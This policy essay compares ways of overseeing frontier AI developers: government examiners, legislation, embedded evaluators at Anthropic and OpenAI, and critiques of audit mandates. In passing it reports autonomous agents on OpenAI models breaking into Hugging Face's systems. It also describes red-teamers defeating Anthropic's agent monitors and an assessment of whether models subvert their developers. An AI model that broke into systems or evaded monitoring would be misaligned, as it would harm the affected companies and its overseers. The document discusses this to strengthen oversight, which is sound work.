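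No private auditor has comparable powers. The OCC funds its examinations with fees from the banks, without an annual vote in Congress. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, so these fees create a weaker conflict of interest than an auditor's fee does. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies to hold a charter and would use charter fees to fund an authority that manages federal testing.

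The record of bank examiners is mixed. The OCC had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost roughly $6 billion on positions the examiners had not understood. The Federal Reserve's supervisors did find serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. But the Fed concluded in its own review that supervisors had been too slow to force a remedy. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine, which is why the OCC rotates its lead examiners and why senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

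### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the nearest thing to a public examiner of frontier AI. It employs more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025. Its researchers measure how much a model can help with hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to break the model's safeguards.

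Developers give the institute access under voluntary agreements. Depending on the developer, this access has included models before release, versions without the usual safeguards (so that testers can see what the model can do) and details of how the safeguards work. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that OpenAI had fixed some of these weaknesses.

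The institute's findings are not binding. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. In 2025 Google gave it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding duties on the most powerful developers, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

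The institute therefore answers the objection that a government could never recruit capable examiners. It provides much less evidence about what happens when an examiner can block a product. Companies might share less with an official who can stop a launch, and that official would face far more pressure than a researcher who can only advise.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

In 2026, the US government was already approving models without a law requiring it to. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary reviews that gave agencies up to 30 days' access to a model, and it expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, doubts that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, because the administration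 had just used export controls against Anthropic.

In 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory tests by the Department of Energy. The current proposal closest to the view in this section is the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release.

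The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require a developer to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits and maintain a given level of human oversight. An auditor who only checks a company against its own published framework cannot impose such requirements. The bill would also introduce civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

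Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" within AI companies. But his bill, like the FRONTIER Act, leaves the testing to independent verification organisations. In Stein and colleagues' terms, private bodies would collect the evidence and officials would judge it, whereas the SAFE AI Act gives both jobs to the state. Officials who have never run the tests may find it hard to tell when a verifier has run them badly.

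Neither bill is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Pay, politics and secrecy

Money is the most practical difficulty. In June 2026 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million a year. If each expert costs $300,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 50 people and no computing, while Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of experts. Trahan and Obernolte's draft of that month would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal scale. At the same cost per expert, that would cover 200 people and leave $40 million for everything else. Britain was already spending about £66 million a year on its institute, so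 $100 million is realistic if Congress wants to spend it.

Even with more staff, government examiners would have to invent methods for evaluating severe risks, as private auditors in Illinois will. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, said that the severe-risk evaluations in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI rely on methods that do not exist yet.

CAISI is also exposed to political pressure. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an AP report that CAISI's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department. An official who can delay a launch worth billions of dollars can use that power to punish a company the president dislikes or spare one he favours. A law could reduce this danger by giving the examiner a fixed term, its own income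 and written criteria, and by letting companies appeal to a court.

Written criteria would also help reduce secrecy. In August five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained about what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called "opaque standards" for judging models. They asked which officials evaluate the risk and which laws allow the government to restrict a release (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Some secrecy is unavoidable, as it is for private auditors. Bank ratings are confidential too, so outsiders usually learn that an examiner was lenient only after a bank has failed.

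### Slow decisions

A government that must approve every model can delay useful products, and the usual remedy is a deadline. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

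This protects developers from an idle agency, but it makes safety depend on staffing. Suppose the agency can finish four reviews in the time allowed and six models arrive. Two of them could be released without a completed review, and a developer might benefit from answering questions slowly. If the law blocked release until the review ended, the same shortage would delay two models that may be safe. The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

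### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

An agency that is short of staff can also meet its deadlines by letting the company do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner in the United States, but it has never had enough engineers to examine every part. The law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's employees. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

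Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing did not send them documents explaining it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings activated the software, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

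Delegation does not always fail, since it had coexisted with a very good safety record for decades. It works best when the technology is familiar and both sides know which parts are dangerous. MCAS was new, and the FAA relied on Boeing to say how much it mattered. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and to review critical design features itself before delegating work on them.

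Most of what matters in a frontier model is new in this sense. Stein and colleagues suggest that tests of the riskiest models might need joint teams of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would probably also depend on the developer's engineers to explain its systems and tools. If the government sends three people to a company with thousands of staff, the company will in practice decide what they look at.

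## The case for voluntary assessment agreed with developers

Private auditors and government examiners both depend on a developer's staff to explain how its systems work, so people who favour voluntary assessment start with the developer's consent. The developer invites outsiders in, and the two sides agree on what the outsiders may see and publish, then improve the terms as they go. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems.

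### Why start with agreements

Nobody yet knows how to measure the most serious AI risks well. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that research on the risks could take decades to mature. He proposes developing risk management the way companies develop software. A company would publish a rough commitment, such as a promise to add safeguards if a model reaches some level of danger, then try it out and issue a better version after seeing what goes wrong. Karnofsky thinks critics should worry less about the rigour of the first version than about how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. He is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company, which is relevant to his call for patience with companies' early drafts.

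Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). So it gives evaluators deep access and expects them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Brundage and colleagues use the same problem of secrecy to argue for compulsory audits, but a company that chooses to be assessed may cooperate more fully than one obeying a law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that legal requirements can make it harder for assessors to get the "buy-in" they need for deeper changes.

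Voluntary agreements are also quick to put in place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators on September 12, 2026. By October 15, 33 days later, his company had given desks to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Illinois's audit requirement, by comparison, begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the law.

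Finally, companies can set a voluntary norm that legislators later make law. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and other leading companies followed, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. By February 2025 METR could list policies from at least eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California, New York and Illinois have since made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Embedded assessment may also become compulsory. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise by November whether the state should require it.

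Voluntary access has already produced unwelcome findings. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, was not legally required to allow the tests.

### The White House accord

The broadest voluntary promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

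1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
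4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

This resembles the arrangement at a listed company, where the board's audit committee hears from both internal and external auditors. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

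The accord's promise of outside auditors has little substance. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a common or government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. A company could hire a friendly consultant for two weeks and show it only a few documents. The consultant could report to the board alone, because none of the four layers requires publication. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

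Still, six rivals have now said publicly that internal checks are not enough. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its outside assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is some evidence that agreements set norms, although OpenAI was also under heavy pressure over its safety incidents by then.

### What the evaluators asked for

The accord left the terms of outside assessment open. More than 200 researchers had already signed a public letter in September setting out minimum conditions for independent evaluation. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they asked for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from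 retaliation. Jefferson Public Radio adds that they wanted evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups, all with the same access as its own safety staff.

A recent investigation had shown why evaluators might want these protections. In July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out why. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

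The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that they wrote, edited and redacted the report partly with a risk in mind: it might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Evaluators rarely admit this so openly. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same worry in private: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

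Both companies had promised that evaluators would be free to publish. Amodei wrote in September that they should be able to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

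Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by newer ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and only redacts confidential information.

Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems for weaknesses. The key was for public models, though, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But the secrets a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, are often the facts an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

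### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Of these four agreements, the one with Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is most like METR's with Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* is the main source for the Anthropic terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of Apollo's.

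| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date announced | Four months |
| Systems open to the team | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records that bear on agreed claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds because sharing is infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property |
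| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo may suggest names |
| Who sets the questions | METR, which may report on risks, incidents and company practices | Both sides agree on four claims, which Apollo then tests |
| Payment and resources | No fee, but METR gets access and free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
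| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Right to say that something is missing | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The most important difference is that METR can look at anything at Anthropic that is not on a short list of exclusions, whereas Apollo can look only at what it and OpenAI have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo's limits apply to the claims, the models and the period under review.

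Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that the monitoring of an AI agent was off for a week. At Anthropic, the METR team could check the records, ask other engineers and publish what it found, unless the details fell into one of the redaction categories. At OpenAI, the engineer would have to be on the approved list, and the week might fall outside the agreed period. Even if neither was a problem, Apollo could not publish the engineer's remark unless it established the fact independently or OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. That right has some value, because repeated refusals would look bad, but readers would still not learn what happened.

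Apollo's four claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth checking, and Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. But a list agreed in advance is less useful for finding problems that neither side thought of.

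Anthropic's terms also have gaps. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when they really matter. The six embedded evaluators also work separately from METR's other staff. Even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the team's work, so the six cannot simply ask a colleague to check a finding.

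METR is also the only organisation at the top of Anthropic's three-level system. At the bottom level, evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. The researchers' letter suggested equal and extensive access for several groups, which neither company offers, since Anthropic gives very good access to one group and OpenAI gives less access to four.

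OpenAI's other three agreements differ from Apollo's and from each other. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, another research nonprofit, will look for gaps in the company's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

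Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. By the accountants' definition it is hardly assurance, because its main readers are the people responsible for the models. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

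### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many researchers thought the November terms fell well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

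Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of credible assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without compulsion, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

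OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

No standard for embedding exists. For ordinary tests, some evaluators follow a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions and has them disclose how they worked. But NPR reports that under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, while OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five for its Astra model and gave it four. A standard would not help much if companies could ignore it. The lack of one also does not explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than those Anthropic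 had published a month earlier, since Anthropic had no standard to follow either.

OpenAI's better defence is that this is a pilot. Apollo itself called it an ambitious first step towards broader access. If OpenAI widens the terms after four months, Karnofsky's argument for starting with a rough version will look stronger. If the second phase has the same limits, observers can fairly conclude that the company never meant to give employee-like access.

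Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a critic, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He has a point, since even JPMorgan Chase's much larger team of resident examiners did not prevent its losses in 2012. Redactions may also be broader in practice than "narrow categories" implies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, after a separate METR study of the company's research in November, one of Anthropic's founders accepted that heavy redactions had made the work harder for others to check.

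### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

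OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and it announced the four agreements a few weeks later. But Korbak wrote that the terms showed Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. Outsiders who don't know what the three shared, or what the rules allowed, cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary policy or punished people for being too open. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be careful. A clear written rule on what employees may tell assessors would help both sides. Anthropic's rule is easier to follow because its staff can talk freely except about a few listed subjects, while an OpenAI employee who isn't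 on the approved list has to go through the company first.

### What a voluntary scheme cannot do

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of a bank examiner but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, whereas no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement, or offering worse terms next time, if METR published something that frightened investors. A contract can give an evaluator some protection while it lasts, but the public cannot enforce it, and other developers would probably hesitate to give access to an evaluator that had sued a developer.

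Companies can also rewrite their public promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete reported that the company had not fully met that commitment. Anthropic had set danger thresholds for the fourth level but had not published the detailed warning tests it had promised. It answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. Karnofsky recommends this kind of revision, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company is improving its policy or backing away from it.

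A voluntary scheme has even less effect on a company that declines to take part. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the same accord as Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not oblige them to let anyone work inside their offices. Developers that did not sign have not even promised to use an outside auditor. Good reports from participating companies may therefore provide little information about the rest of the industry.

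A developer could make its promise of outside assessment harder to break by writing it into its published safety framework. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the promise would be enforceable until the developer changed the document. Anthropic seems to accept that voluntary agreement is not enough, since its draft federal bill would make outside review compulsory.

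## The case against audit mandates

Anthropic's draft is one of several bills that would make outside review compulsory, and two groups of critics oppose such mandates for different reasons. Technology trade associations say the mandates would require audits nobody can yet perform, at high cost and with little benefit. Several sociologists, legal scholars and digital rights advocates instead expect companies to pass their audits easily and then use the results to fend off regulators, courts and the public.

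### No standards and no auditors

NetChoice, an association of internet companies, set out the trade groups' case when the Illinois bill reached a House committee in May 2026. Bos (2026) argued on its behalf in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the bill relied on auditing standards that did not exist and assigned nobody to write them. Developers, Bos argued, would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties.

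Bos also objected to vague terms. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but did not specify whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance was reasonable. An auditor cannot check a company against an undefined limit, so in her view the audit "becomes theater". This objection has less force against the final Act, under which auditors mostly compare a developer with its own published framework. But frameworks can be vague too. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), which supports the law, notes that some developers promise only that they "may also solicit external expert input", so no auditor could find that they had broken the promise.

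NetChoice (2026) later repeated its case in a letter asking the governor for a veto. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) also asked for a veto, warning of "process for process's sake". Trade groups have an interest in fewer rules, but people who favour outside checks describe the field similarly. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) called AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results get less reliable as tests expand from one model to several interacting agents.

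The other complaint is cost. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Illinois exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, but Kudon expects more of them to pass that threshold as they grow. He also complained that Illinois had departed from the approach shared by California and New York.

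In California, the trade group TechNet made a similar complaint about SB 813, the bill that created the state's designation for verifiers. Ohio was considering its own scheme and Connecticut a pilot, so a developer could face several incompatible definitions of best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission that the bill then proposed could set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. In a letter quoted in the Assembly's analysis of the bill, the Chamber wrote that established standards bodies bring in thousands of experts over many years.

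### How the sponsors replied

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the audits, according to Capitol News Illinois. That is probably half true, because accounting firms know how to gather evidence but employ few experts on frontier models, and many of the specialists have only run tests. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* claims more modestly that independent assessors exist but lack resources.

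Legislators also changed the Illinois bill after John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The amendments set out who could conduct audits and what auditors had to examine, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. In California, the senator who introduced SB 813 agreed to align its standards with existing ones and to accept audits that companies had already commissioned under similar rules.

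The main reply is that the legal duty has to come first, because few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. The NYU Stern center expects the Illinois law to speed up the development of methods and expertise, and thinks the time before 2028 is long enough. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law, makes the same argument about assessing whether a framework is good enough. No authoritative standard exists for that, so regulators would have to write one, and the essay argues that the legislature should impose the duty first.

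Anthropic's view was once close to the trade groups'. In 2024 it expected that some testing would eventually become mandatory, but wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders because the dangers were "clearly here". Nobody had settled the testing methods in the meantime, but Anthropic had changed its estimate of the risk. In their letters, the trade groups discuss the harm from bad audits at length but say little about the risk of going without audits.

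Some trade groups have also opposed bills that would provide what they say AI auditing lacks. California's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a channel for reporting misconduct and a 12-month wait before an auditor could take a job with a client. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes the Business Software Alliance's complaint that AI auditing lacks standards, rules for auditors' conduct and resources, yet the alliance opposed the bill, as did CCIA, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce. The alliance objects to any audit regime for private companies and prefers impact assessments, which companies can usually write themselves. Its position is therefore consistent, but it would still object if good auditors were plentiful. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law creating the register, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

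### Why auditors end up checking paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) how an audit can fail even when everyone follows the rules. From the 1980s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could rarely judge the quality of surgery or teaching directly, so they checked whether the institution had a system for managing quality. Power called this the "control of control". Here is how it could happen at an AI developer:

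1. The developer promises to catch any AI agent that tries to bypass its security. No auditor can read the records of millions of agent sessions.
2. The auditor asks for proof of a monitoring process instead, such as a written policy, a log of alerts and a signature for each alert that somebody reviewed.
3. Managers learn what the auditor wants and start judging reviewers by the number of alerts they sign off. A reviewer who clears 300 an hour now looks better than one who spends a day on a strange case.
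4. The records improve and the auditor gives a clean opinion, although the monitoring has become worse.

Power also noticed that failures seldom discredit auditing, because the usual response to a scandal is to demand more of it.

Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an outside assessor had to review Facebook's privacy programme every two years. PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

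Power interpreted cases and did not measure how often auditors drift toward checking paperwork. Auditors can avoid this drift by running direct tests. Accountants learned to count inventory themselves, and METR tested Anthropic's monitoring by trying to defeat it. But such tests can take weeks, and an auditor working for a fixed annual fee would be tempted to check for signatures instead.

### Keeping the formal structure apart from the work

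In Power's example, a well-meant check changes what people do. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that adopt a formal structure and carry on as before. They argued that organisations adopt the offices and procedures society expects because these bring legitimacy, money and customers. The expected structure often interferes with the work, so the organisation keeps the two separate. Schools, for example, check teachers' credentials carefully but seldom look closely at what happens in the classroom.

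Suppose investors and legislators come to expect every serious AI company to have a safety committee, and a developer sets one up. A committee that could stop a launch would disrupt a schedule that depends on competitors, so the developer has it review each model only after the sales team has announced the release date. The committee keeps careful minutes and reports to the board. Nobody has to lie, and the members may sincerely think their review matters. An auditor who confirms that the committee exists and meets regularly makes the company look more responsible without changing how it launches models.

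Later research found this separation in ordinary companies. James Westphal and Edward Zajac showed in 2001 that many large American companies announced share buybacks and then bought few or no shares. But Meyer and Rowan also expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, because it would expose the gap. Their theory is therefore a better argument against shallow audits than against auditing. An auditor would quickly find the problem by comparing the dates of the committee's meetings with those of the launch announcements.

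### When courts accept the company's version

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, added the courts to this account. In *Working Law* (2016) and earlier studies of employment discrimination, she argued that when a law is ambiguous, the companies it binds can shape its meaning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal opportunity officers and grievance procedures. These spread from company to company until they were widely regarded as good practice, and judges began to treat their presence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

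A law might require "reasonable care" in the use of AI hiring software. Vendors' lawyers decide that a careful company has an AI policy, a responsible officer and a yearly audit, and consultants sell this package to the whole industry. When a rejected applicant sues, her lawyer sees the clean audit and advises her to settle for a small sum. If she continues, the judge notes that the vendor did what careful vendors do, and may never ask whether the auditor tested the version of the software that rejected her. Other companies read the ruling and buy the same audit.

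Edelman and colleagues examined about 1,000 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. This is stronger evidence than Power or Meyer and Rowan offered, though it concerns judges' reasoning, not whether the employers discriminated. Some structures do change outcomes. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that women and Black employees made broader gains after employers made particular people responsible for diversity than after they introduced diversity training.

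California's verifier law allows the process Edelman described, because each judge or jury decides how much weight to give an audit. Courts may examine audits closely while few developers have them, but once every developer has one, a judge may start to treat a clean report as proof of care, which is roughly the presumption that legislators removed from the bill.

### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied these worries to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), written for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. They used "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, to describe audits that give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. A weak audit can be worse than none if it excuses the harm it was supposed to reveal. Goodman and Trehu wanted to keep audits, but with lawmakers specifying who conducts them, what they examine, why and how.

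The hiring software company HireVue is a frequent example. In January 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found no bias problems in its assessments. The auditor had examined only the software's use for early-career candidates, not the facial analysis for which HireVue had become notorious. The audit may have been good within those limits, but few readers of the announcement would have known about them. Loose use of the word "audit" makes such misunderstandings more likely, and Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, warns that the word may lose its meaning.

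### Legal duties and minimum effort

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supports outside assessment but shares many of these concerns. Matt O'Shaughnessy made his point that legal requirements invite minimal compliance in guidelines he and his colleagues published at CDT in September 2026. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law, which seems to have been too narrow to change much.

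Suppose a law requires tests of hiring software for bias by sex and race. A careful vendor that also tests for age and disability drops those extra tests after its lawyers point out that they cost money and could help a plaintiff. Another vendor, which had tested nothing, starts running the two required tests. CDT's warning fits the first vendor, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's argument that strong requirements prevent testing for show fits the second. Whether applicants gain overall depends on how many vendors of each type there are. The danger of lowering standards is probably smaller for frontier models, because the Illinois audit checks promises that developers write themselves. But this also means a developer can make its next audit easier by promising less.

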